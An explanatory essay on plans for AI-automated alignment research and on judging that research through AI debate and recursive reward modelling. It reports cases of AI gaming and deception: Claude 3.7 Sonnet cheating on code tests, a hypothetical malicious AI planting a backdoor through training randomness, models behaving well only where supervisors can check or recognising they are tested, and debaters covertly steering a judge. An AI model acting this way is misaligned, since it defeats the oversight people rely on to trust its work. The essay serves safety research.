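# Using debate to judge alignment research done by AI

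## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and where judging comes in

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of this work, from the first idea to the experiment and the write-up. Several AI companies expect to depend on it because they doubt that human researchers can keep pace with the systems they are building. People would still have to decide which of the AI's results, plans and safety claims deserve trust, and they may not be able to. One proposed way to help them is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge.

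"Alignment" concerns what a system tries to do, not how clever or virtuous it is. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example of an aligned system that runs a massive phishing operation for a scammer who asked for one.

Some alignment research is empirical, meaning that an experiment can test its claims by the time somebody has to judge them. Suppose a team says it has a detector for hidden misbehaviour in models. The team can train several models to misbehave, mix them with ordinary ones, run the detector on them all, and count the hits and false alarms. Because the team planted the misbehaviour, it knows the right answer, called the ground truth, without relying on anyone's opinion.

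Other alignment research is conceptual, meaning that people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, because no experiment or proof is available in time. One example is the claim that a system trained to win human approval will, once it is far more capable than its trainers, behave well only as long as they can still correct it. Nobody has such a system to test, and by the time somebody does, the decision to build it will already have been made. A conceptual claim can become testable later, with a better model or a cleverer experiment.

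Few people do alignment research. According to an estimate that Transformer cites, about 100 researchers worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. By 2025 the number had grown sixfold. Training more researchers takes years. Meanwhile, AI companies use their current models to help develop the next ones, so the systems that need aligning may arrive faster than any human team can study them.

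### From the alignment MVP to Superalignment

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed the plan in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He borrowed the term "minimal viable product" (MVP) from start-ups, which use it for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. An alignment MVP is an AI that is aligned and capable enough to advance alignment research faster than people can alone. It does not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster than they do and in many copies at once. Its builders also do not need a complete solution to alignment, which Leike thought might be too hard for humans to find unaided. They only need to get one system right, which then helps with the next.

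In December 2022, Leike described the design in more detail in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. A research AI doesn't need an internet connection, persistent memory or long-term goals of its own. It can also be slow and expensive by commercial standards, since it doesn't have to win customers. But developers would use its research to build its successors, so a misaligned system could gain power through that research. Leike concluded that people must therefore scrutinise the research more closely than other AI output.

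One worry is that an AI able to do alignment research could also speed up work on making AI more capable. Leike answered it in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Large training runs take months, he said, so people could use the research AI before a more capable successor appeared. He added that the alignment community is much smaller than the community working on capabilities, and so gains more if both get the same help. That second argument assumes the help is equal, but Leike himself divided the work into ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding and running experiments, and the rest, such as deciding which experiments would improve a safety method. He expected the first group of tasks to be automated anyway. Alignment researchers would have to work out how to automate the second, where experts disagree most about what good work looks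 like.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023 with *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over those four years. The team would first develop a training method that still works on tasks people find hard to evaluate, then search the resulting model for problematic behaviour and internals. Finally, it would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its checks caught them.

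The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left in May 2024, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. One of them said OpenAI had never specified how to calculate the 20%. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike publicly complained of the same shortage. The episode is poor evidence on whether the plan can work, since the team hardly got to try it.

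Later that month Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company, to lead a team working on what Fortune (2024) quoted him as calling "the superalignment mission". The team's topics included automated alignment research. He remained hopeful in 2026, though Transformer reports that he conceded the field was still working "on easy mode" because current models were not really superhuman.

### How far automation had come by late 2026

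Both companies published measurements of their own progress in September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI judged that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) for every day of human labour. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it expects that such a system could also do alignment research.

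The agents still needed a good deal of steering. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also counted successes only on tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, using an AI classifier, and left out the uncertain cases. That is a sensible way to measure coding, but nobody can infer from these figures how well the agents do on conceptual work, where people dispute the outcome itself.

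Anthropic built an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research non-profit, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

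Claude helped produce these numbers as well as the work they measure. An agent based on Claude sorted some 15,000 tasks into levels, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, and Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index also covers AI development in general, of which safety is a small part. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these shares are conservative, because Anthropic classed work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

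An outside check followed in November. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had extensive access to the company. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

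In alignment research, the clearest success came from a task with a score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment of April 2026 in which nine Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. The score made it easy to judge which team had done better. Choosing what to work on has no such score, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals.

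### The research loop and its three judgements

Automated alignment research runs in a loop. An AI produces a piece of work, such as a new method for training models not to deceive their users. A person, a person with AI assistance, or a model that stands in for a person then evaluates it. The developer uses the verdict to pick the best proposal out of many, to reward the AI in training so that it produces more work of the kind that scored well, or both. Finally, the developer applies the chosen method to the next AI system, which does the next round of research. Leike called this bootstrapping. He wanted the first research AI to work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, and did not expect it to align a superintelligence.

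Choosing the proposals a judge scores highest tends to favour those the judge overrates, so the judge's errors don't average out. Suppose the judge's score for a proposal is J = Q + E, where Q is the proposal's real quality and E is the judge's error. A developer who generates a thousand proposals and keeps the one with the highest J will tend to get both a high Q and a high E. If the judge's errors vary more than the proposals' quality, the winner will have won mostly because of error. Training the AI on the judge's verdicts has a similar effect, since the AI learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure when people optimise hard for it.

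Evaluation also limits how fast the loop can run. Leike told AXRP that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, for a gain of up to a thousandfold. If people still do 1% of the tasks and the AI's share takes no time, output can rise at most a hundredfold, because the human work becomes the bottleneck. Something similar has already happened with software at Anthropic. The Next Web reports that human review of code became the bottleneck there once Claude was writing so much of it.

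People have to judge at three places in the loop. Most often, they judge a single result, deciding whether the experiment shows what the write-up claims or whether a bug produced the effect. Often somebody can check by rerunning the code or trying the method on fresh data, and a mistake may waste no more than one project.

A second judgement is which research agenda to pursue. An agenda is a programme of work together with a claim about why it will help solve alignment. A laboratory has to decide, for instance, whether to put its researchers and computing power into reading a model's internal workings or into methods for supervising its behaviour. Good results within an agenda do not show that it will help solve alignment, because a programme can produce many sound papers on a problem that turns out not to matter. The claim that an agenda will help is also mostly about systems that do not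 exist yet.

The overall safety assessment is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. A developer has to use evidence from systems it has tested to judge one it has not yet trained or released. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence about a more capable system working independently. Someone who disagrees cannot test his claim by running the dangerous case. A mistake in this assessment also does the most harm, because the system that passes goes on to do the next round of research.

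In September 2026, OpenAI still relied on people at all three places. They set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### Debate and recursive reward modelling

The standard way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This method stops working once the raters can no longer tell good answers from bad. Debate is one of a group of methods, called scalable oversight, that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

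Researchers then at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018. In its barest form it has these rules:

1. The judge, or whoever runs the debate, poses a question, such as whether a certain experiment supports its stated conclusion.
2. Two AI debaters, often copies of the same model, take opposite sides.
3. They make statements in turn, each seeing what the other has said, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge, a person or a model standing in for one, reads the exchange and names a winner.
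5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, for example +1 and −1.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. A debater therefore has nothing to gain from covering up its opponent's mistakes, and wins by finding a flaw and explaining it so that the judge can see it. The reward depends on the judge's verdict, not on whether the debater is right. The designers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, and a theorem from the theory of computation supports this under idealised conditions.

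Recursive reward modelling, the method Leike favoured, is closely related to debate. People evaluate an AI's work with the help of AI assistants, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings and supplies the reward for training the next AI. That AI can then help people evaluate harder work, and the process repeats. The assistant may criticise the work, but the method does not require a second AI to defend it. Leike did not expect the process to continue indefinitely, and wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that it only had to go far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

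Researchers hold four positions on whether people can make the three judgements, with or without such help. Leike argues that judging research is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment, so people with AI assistance can supervise researchers whose work they could not do themselves. Advocates of debate hold that two AIs with opposed interests will expose enough of each other's errors for a human judge to reach the right verdict on questions beyond the judge's own competence. Critics of both positions reply that judging conceptual alignment work takes the same understanding as doing it, and that a judge who lacks this understanding cannot get it by listening to persuasive AIs. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, would first automate the research that experiments can test, then use the results to make the remaining conceptual work easier to judge.

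## The case that judging research is easier than producing it

Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation", meaning that it is easier to judge whether a piece of work is good than to produce it. He thought people who spent their time judging could speed up research even if the AI produced somewhat worse work than they would.

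### Leike's examples

His most rigorous example comes from computer science. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and the class NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Suppose someone has to set 100 switches on or off so that they satisfy a long list of conditions. A computer can check a proposed setting by going through the list once, but to find one it may have to search through 2^100 possibilities, or about 10^30. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve, though nobody has proved this.

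This asymmetry applies to proving that a solution exists, which takes only a setting that satisfies all the conditions. There may be no short proof that none exists. Similarly, a reader can often confirm a specific flaw in a research paper once somebody has pointed it out, but has no comparable way to confirm that the paper has no other flaws.

Leike's other examples are informal. A sport is only worth watching if playing it well is hard and the audience can still tell who is ahead. Football fans look at the scoreboard, and viewers of the computer game StarCraft compare the players' armies and economies. Buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, even on vague qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. Employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Leike admitted that these judgments are imperfect, but if they were uninformative, promotions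 and dismissals would be close to random, and companies would gain nothing by putting effort into them.

Leike also gave nutritional supplements as an example of a market in which judging fails. Supplements often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and buyers can't find this out without expensive laboratory equipment, so low-quality products flood the market. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who rejects the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, has other counterexamples from everyday products. The owner of a phone with a bad battery notices within a day, but someone who takes a useless supplement may never notice. Conceptual alignment research is closer to the supplement, since nobody can try the idea out before relying on it. Leike called it an important open question how much easier evaluation is than generation when there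 is no feedback from the real world.

Academic research was his last example, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, later used it too. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that he needs months or years to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good, though catching fraud might take longer. He did not expect this advantage to last indefinitely. He noted that GPT-3 could not reliably detect misbehaviour by GPT-4, even though evaluation is easier than generation. He expected teams of experts to spend a lot of time on every example used to train systems only somewhat smarter than people. That would be much more expensive than automatic checks, such as tests that a piece of code has to pass, which developers can run on huge numbers of examples for almost nothing.

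A reader can often recognise a bad paper in a couple of hours, but it can take much longer to recognise that a competent paper is right and that its result will matter. In psychology, many researchers spent years building on findings that later failed to replicate. A smaller example from alignment research is contrast-consistent search, a method that was supposed to identify which statements a model believes from its internal workings. By one researcher's rough and admittedly contentious estimate, the field took four to eight months to decide that the method was bad, although many people had read the original paper.

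### Cheap judging and reliable judging

Aschenbrenner's comparison of hours shows that judging research takes little time. But the plan works only if the judgements are also reliable enough to act on, which the comparison doesn't show.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 10 are sound. A reviewer spends two hours on each and accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. She therefore accepts 9 sound proposals and 99 unsound ones. Judging the proposals took far less work than writing them, and she was right about 90% of them, yet 11 of every 12 she accepted are unsound. For most of the accepted proposals to be sound, she would have to accept fewer than 1% of the unsound ones.

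Rejecting a good proposal matters much less than accepting a bad one, because a developer can use more computing power to generate others, as Leike pointed out in an online discussion of his 2022 plan. He also distinguished two versions of the principle that judging research is easier than producing it. In the strong version, people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones unaided, or at least never accept a bad one. Leike thought this was unlikely to be true, although it might hold for the first systems that do useful alignment research. He was optimistic about a weaker version, in which people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than people with AI assistance are at generating them.

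The weaker version only compares two abilities. People who are very poor at writing alignment proposals could be better at judging them and still accept mostly bad ones. To rely on the judge, a developer needs to know how often the judge is wrong.

The acceptable error rate depends on how the developer uses the reviewer's judgments. A company that runs thousands of copies of a research AI can pursue many ideas at once, including some that a reviewer overrated, and later work will expose many of the mistakes. This makes errors about single results more tolerable, but not errors in an overall safety assessment.

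### The NeurIPS experiment

Leike's best evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where the organisers had two committees independently review a sample of the submitted papers. Leike reports in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that the committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. He considered 77% incredibly high given that the reviewers spent roughly 1% as much time as the authors.

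Much of that agreement would have happened by chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, both would accept 6.25% of them (0.25 × 0.25) and both would reject 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75), so they would agree on 62.5%. The real committees' agreement rate was 14.5 percentage points higher, which is 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

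The papers that got in show the problem more clearly. The committees disagreed on 23% of submissions. If both accepted the same share, half of these disagreements, or 11.5% of all submissions, were papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. The first committee accepted 25% of submissions in total, so the second would have turned down 46% of its choices. A somewhat different acceptance rate changes the figures but does not remove the problem:

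| Acceptance rate | Agreement expected by chance | Share of the way from chance to perfect agreement | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 28% | 58% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 39% | 46% |
| 30% | 58% | 45% | 38% |

Leike compared the committees favourably with the people OpenAI paid to rate its models' answers, who agreed with each other about 70 to 80% of the time. The committees' 77% falls inside that range. But if the raters were choosing the better of two answers, they would have agreed 50% of the time by guessing. A typical figure of 75% would then put them halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which is further than the committees got.

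He also reported that the committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated worthy of a talk or a spotlight, the conference's highest distinctions. If this means that the second committee accepted 94% of the papers the first had rated this highly, then reviewers recognise excellent papers very well. But it may instead mean that the committees agreed on 94% of all papers about whether to give such a rating. That would show almost nothing, because two committees that each picked 3% of papers at random would also agree 94% of the time.

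Even perfect agreement would not show that the committees were right. Suppose each reviewer's score is J = Q + S + N. Here Q is the paper's real quality, S is an error that all reviewers share, such as a weakness for fashionable topics, and N is an error peculiar to that reviewer. If the three are independent, the correlation between two reviewers' scores is

(Var Q + Var S) / (Var Q + Var S + Var N).

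If all three variances equal 1, the correlation is 2/3. It is also 2/3 if Q has variance 0, S has variance 2 and N has variance 1, in which case the scores contain no information about quality. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, and adding reviewers doesn't help, because averaging their scores removes N but not S.

Leike anticipated part of this objection. He drew the conclusion only for "the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS", and left open whether such papers advance science. The committee can't be wrong about whether a paper succeeds at that task, because its decision defines success. But whether an alignment method works doesn't depend on what reviewers decide.

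Leike asked whether his critics would have treated the experiment as evidence against automating alignment research if reviewers had agreed no more often than chance. They should have, so the above-chance agreement is some evidence in his favour. It makes it unlikely that reviewers respond only to noise, but it falls far short of the accuracy the plan needs when most proposals are bad.

### Whether people could convince each other

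Leike next argues, without relying on data, that anyone who thinks people can't judge alignment research should be as pessimistic about research by humans as about research by AI. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem couldn't persuade anyone to use the solution, because others couldn't tell whether it was any good. Every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a February 2023 talk, Leike said that we would then "have to wait for everyone to have the same alignment ideas".

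Wei Dai, a computer engineer who did early work on digital currencies, answered that the more likely problem is that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws, so a bad alignment proposal may convince them as easily as a good one. He pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. He added that turning the argument into formal mathematics is difficult and doesn't solve the problem, because people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match what they care about. Even if people learn to distrust their first impression and keep looking for flaws, they still have to decide when they have looked long enough to run the system.

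Another participant in the discussion replied that recognising a good encryption system is plainly easier than inventing one, even if people sometimes get it wrong. Dai objected that this comparison leaves out the work needed before anyone could judge a system like AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers first had to discover the various ways of attacking such systems, and Dai guessed that designing AES with this knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much work as acquiring it. Even with that knowledge, nobody can prove AES secure. Leike's figure of 12 hours for reviewing similarly excludes the years the reviewers spent learning their field. Machine learning already has experts with that training, but it isn't clear that anyone yet has the equivalent for conceptual questions about systems much smarter than people.

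Dai's answer defeats the argument as Leike stated it. Leike considered a world in which people can recognise good proposals and one in which nobody can convince anyone. Dai described a third, in which people convince each other all the time, often of things that are false. Leike also writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress, which suggests that persuasion works poorly in their field.

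Another weakness of the comparison with human research is that human authors may make honest mistakes but rarely set out to write a proposal that looks safe and isn't. When people accept a colleague's proposal, they rely partly on the colleague's good intentions and track record. They can't rely on either with an AI that has learned from their verdicts what they overrate, so they may judge its proposals less accurately than a colleague's.

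How easy it is to fool reviewers depends on how closely they examine the work. One participant in the discussion replied that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work, but that in a long one, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, doing good work soon becomes the easier way to get a high score. If that is right, the two-hour review that makes evaluation look so quick is also the kind most likely to fail, and a developer would have to give up some of the time saved to make evaluation reliable.

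### The exceptions Leike accepts

Leike never claimed that judging work is always easier than producing it. For example, writing your signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is really yours. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

He also accepted in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that work is harder to judge when its author wants to deceive the judge. His example was a malicious AI that writes code for training another model. By controlling only the random numbers used in training, it can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that it can exploit later. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will find nothing wrong with the code.

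People usually test doubtful code by running it, but if they suspect it will attack the computer it runs on, they have to judge it by reading. Leike cited Rice's theorem, according to which no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, such as never deleting a file. He conceded that rewriting suspicious code from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it, which would reverse the principle.

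He also conceded that Goodhart's law applies to any measure of research quality, and that developers who optimise one too hard will get alignment research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. He still thought such measures could be useful for a while. That would help only if people noticed when a measure had stopped working.

Finally, an AI may know something that it can't explain. Leike discussed a thought experiment about a system that predicts biological processes very well and uses this skill to design a drug. Even with a similarly capable assistant, people couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without trials on humans, and the trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. His answer was that people should throw out any work for which the AI can't provide evidence. They would lose some correct results, which he thought affordable in alignment research. (He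 treated obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can locate the flaw, in much the same way.)

The rule of discarding work one can't judge protects people only from work they know they can't evaluate. In his 2023 talk, Leike sorted tasks into levels by how many rounds of recursive reward modelling people need to judge them. People can judge level-one work unaided, and level-two work with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. A large computer program might be at level two, because people can't find all its bugs but can confirm a bug an assistant points out. Leike hoped that a lot of useful alignment research would be at this level. He also said that he didn't know how to reliably tell which level a task is on, and he named this as a core open problem. An AI might understand the levels better than its supervisors, he said, and it could then behave well on tasks people can check and do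 as it likes on the others.

### Leike's view from 2024 to 2026

By July 2024, Leike put more weight on how hard it is to say what good alignment research is. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a talk he gave soon after moving to Anthropic, he described the problem as supervising AI on "fuzzy" tasks, which may not have one clear, correct answer. He counted alignment research among the hard cases because researchers often have no ground truth for it. He still repeated that evaluation is easier than generation "in particular for alignment research".

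The experiments Leike presented gave this claim mixed support. In one, his team at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded where they were, and the trained critic missed fewer of them than ChatGPT did. More importantly, the team tested whether the critic helped people reach the right verdict, by asking them to tell working solutions from broken ones without running the code. People did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be noise, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

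An earlier experiment had looked more encouraging because AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries of texts. But finding more flaws doesn't ensure correct judgment. Most long pieces of work have some flaws, and the judge has to decide whether any of them is serious enough to invalidate the conclusion.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that training can change how easy an answer is to judge. People had 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to a school-level mathematics problem was right. When the team trained the model only to get correct answers, people became worse at judging its solutions. The team then trained it to convince a small checking model as well, while a second, "sneaky" model tried to pass off wrong solutions as right. People became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions, but the model performed well below its potential.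 So even if judging human work is easier than producing it today, the same may not be true of work by an AI trained only to get results.

Leike also proposed a way to measure how well reviewers evaluate work when no ground truth exists. An experimenter takes a piece of work of unknown quality, deliberately adds a flaw, and tests whether reviewers can find it. The altered version is almost certainly worse than the original, so the experimenter knows which of the two is better. The method could give a developer an error rate, which Leike's examples from sport and shopping can't provide. Leike acknowledged that the main difficulty is making the planted flaws resemble natural ones. This is a serious obstacle for conceptual alignment research, because nobody yet knows how to describe or plant the flaws people most need to catch.

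In January 2026, Leike published *Alignment is not solved* on his blog and wrote in the subtitle that it "increasingly looks solvable". He listed warning signs from earlier models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of cheating on tests of its code. This is a simple case of an AI passing an evaluation without doing the task, and developers caught it because they could look at the code. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as adding that the problem has not yet been solved, even if it is solvable.

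Leike had also become more explicit about where judging is hard. In a post on X, he wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste, an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. His team had therefore set its automated alignment researchers to work on scalable oversight. He still expected them to move on to fuzzier problems, on which humans can give only weak supervision, once progress on scalable oversight had improved the means of judging such work.

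Even if we start with crisp tasks, the work still involves fuzzy judgement. An AI that runs a well-defined experiment has to decide how to organise the code, what to plot, and which odd results to investigate. People can't check every choice, and if all copies of a model share a bias, they will make the same mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In the model of reviewers' scores above, the shared error S is large on these tasks, so a second opinion adds little.

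Current models may also do worse work on tasks that are very hard to check. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, reports that models barely seem to try on these tasks, especially conceptual work and writing. This is one researcher's impression from using them, but if it is right, most conceptual proposals that reach a reviewer will be poor, and even if the reviewer mistakenly accepts only a small share of the poor ones, they will make up much of what is accepted.

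## The case for judging research by debate between AIs

People can often confirm a flaw once someone points it out, so proponents of debate would train a second AI, as capable as the one that did the research, to point out flaws. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei based the method on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting.

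### Why a lie should lose

A critic that points out flaws may be wrong or lying, so its criticism needs to be criticised too. In a debate, the debaters keep criticising each other's claims until the point in dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The AI arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would have felt sure of Bali before hearing the objection, and of Alaska before hearing the reply. The debate therefore ends when one AI resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure.

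The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. A debater who abandons that line ("no, Hawaii!") loses, because the objection to its first answer still stands. If both debaters are strong, the line they choose is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate the moves, but he can read the score and infer who is probably the better player. The debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Developers can arrange this by having a model debate a copy of itself.

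In this version the debaters choose what to argue and may agree. Samuel Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described experiments at New York University and Anthropic that instead assign each debater a side. A listener asked why he didn't copy peer review, in which authors believe what they submit. Bowman replied that nobody can assume a language model believes what it submits. He thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, was a better comparison.

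Bowman also wanted the judge to favour an answer only after hearing fully satisfactory reasons for it, and otherwise to stay at 50-50, even if one side argued much better. Many debates would then end without a result, but a developer could rely more on the results it did get.

### What the judge has to do

A developer could use debate to train an AI to do alignment research, to choose between research agendas, or to review a safety assessment.

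In training, the AI would earn a reward when its work survives a debate. This takes far more verdicts than people can give, so Irving and colleagues would train a model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most debates. Training can tolerate many random mistakes by the judge, because they don't push it in any particular direction, but it can't tolerate systematic ones. A model judge may also fail to correct its mistakes through debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges corrected theirs, but weaker AI judges did not.

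A laboratory chooses between agendas only occasionally, so the judge has to be right about the particular case. In the holiday example, if the judge can rank any two destinations, a debate of two statements is enough to find the best of thousands, because a debater who opens with any other destination loses when the opponent names a better one. But the judge can't rank two agendas, so the debaters first have to break the comparison into claims the judge can assess.

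Even if a judge picks the right agenda, the debaters may have deliberately influenced the judge's other beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can pick the one that also serves another aim. For example, an AI could argue correctly for one agenda over another while choosing examples that make a third look hopeless. In their mathematical model, biases too small to affect the verdict can still convey information about a separate question, and the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

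To review a safety assessment, the judge has to weigh all the evidence together. Suppose a developer runs three tests for deception, each of which has a 10% chance of passing a deceptive model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three pass a deceptive model is 1 in 1,000. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is in a test, the chance is 1 in 10. An assessment that wrongly assumed independence would then understate the risk a hundredfold, even if all three test reports were accurate.

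A debate about only one of the tests would reveal nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues saw this problem in 2018 and proposed that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work when the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition, but weren't sure about other cases. A critic could object that the three tests are not independent. The judge would then have to decide how closely their failures are linked, which perhaps nobody has measured. Irving and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate still has no good solution to this problem.

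*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes newer rules that help with one kind of weak argument. The critic can win by showing that small errors in the other side's supporting claims could too easily change its conclusion. In the paper's example, an AI defends its own social-science paper, which makes an assumption that is justified if most published papers support it. If the AI claims that two-thirds of them do when no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive are not, and ten random checks of those it counts would miss every error only about 6% of the time. If it claims only 50 papers out of 99, one error could reverse the conclusion, and the critic would have to check all 50. Under the newer rules, the AI loses for relying on such a narrow majority.

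This would rightly penalise a safety assessment that fails if a single result is wrong. But both sides must agree beforehand on how the supporting claims combine, as they do with a majority vote. In the example of the three tests, the two sides disagree about how the claims combine.

### A debate about detecting deception

Suppose a laboratory is considering an agenda based on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The plan is to train a probe to recognise when a model is deceiving its user, then rely on it for a much more capable successor. Two AIs, an advocate and a critic, debate whether the probe would detect deception in that successor. The judge is a machine-learning researcher who has never worked on probes. (The debate and its figures are invented.)

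The advocate begins by saying that the probe caught 95% of lies in three models, with 1% false alarms, and did no worse on the largest, which took ten times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The judge finds this convincing. The critic replies that the models lied only because a prompt told them to, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction instead of the deception. A model that deceives people for its own reasons would have no such instruction.

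The advocate cites a second experiment, in which the prompts didn't mention lying and the models lied because earlier training had rewarded it. The probe still caught 90% of the lies. The critic objects that most of the conversations in this experiment were reworded copies of those used to train the probe, so the probe may simply have recognised them. The advocate denies this.

The debaters' disagreement about a model that doesn't exist has narrowed to whether two files contain the same conversations. The critic quotes five pairs, and the judge opens the files and compares them, which she can do without knowing anything about probes. If the conversations match, the advocate loses, even if everything else it said was true. This rule keeps debates short, because the critic doesn't have to answer every argument.

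The critic's win would not show that the probe will fail on the successor, since the probe might have done just as well on fresh conversations. Under Bowman's rule, the judge should leave the original question open.

Now suppose the files have nothing in common. A good critic would know this and raise a different objection. It might argue that a much more capable model could learn to hide its deception from the probe. The advocate answers that the probe kept working as the models grew tenfold. The critic points out that none of those models knew about the probe. The judge can check this in the training records, and the advocate concedes it.

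At this point the debaters agree on every fact the judge could check, but they still disagree about whether the probe would work. The judge has to decide how far results from three models that didn't know about a probe apply to a more capable model that does. More rounds may produce better analogies, but there is no more evidence for her to check. Her verdict will depend largely on how abruptly she expects a model's behaviour to change as it becomes more capable, and alignment researchers disagree about that too.

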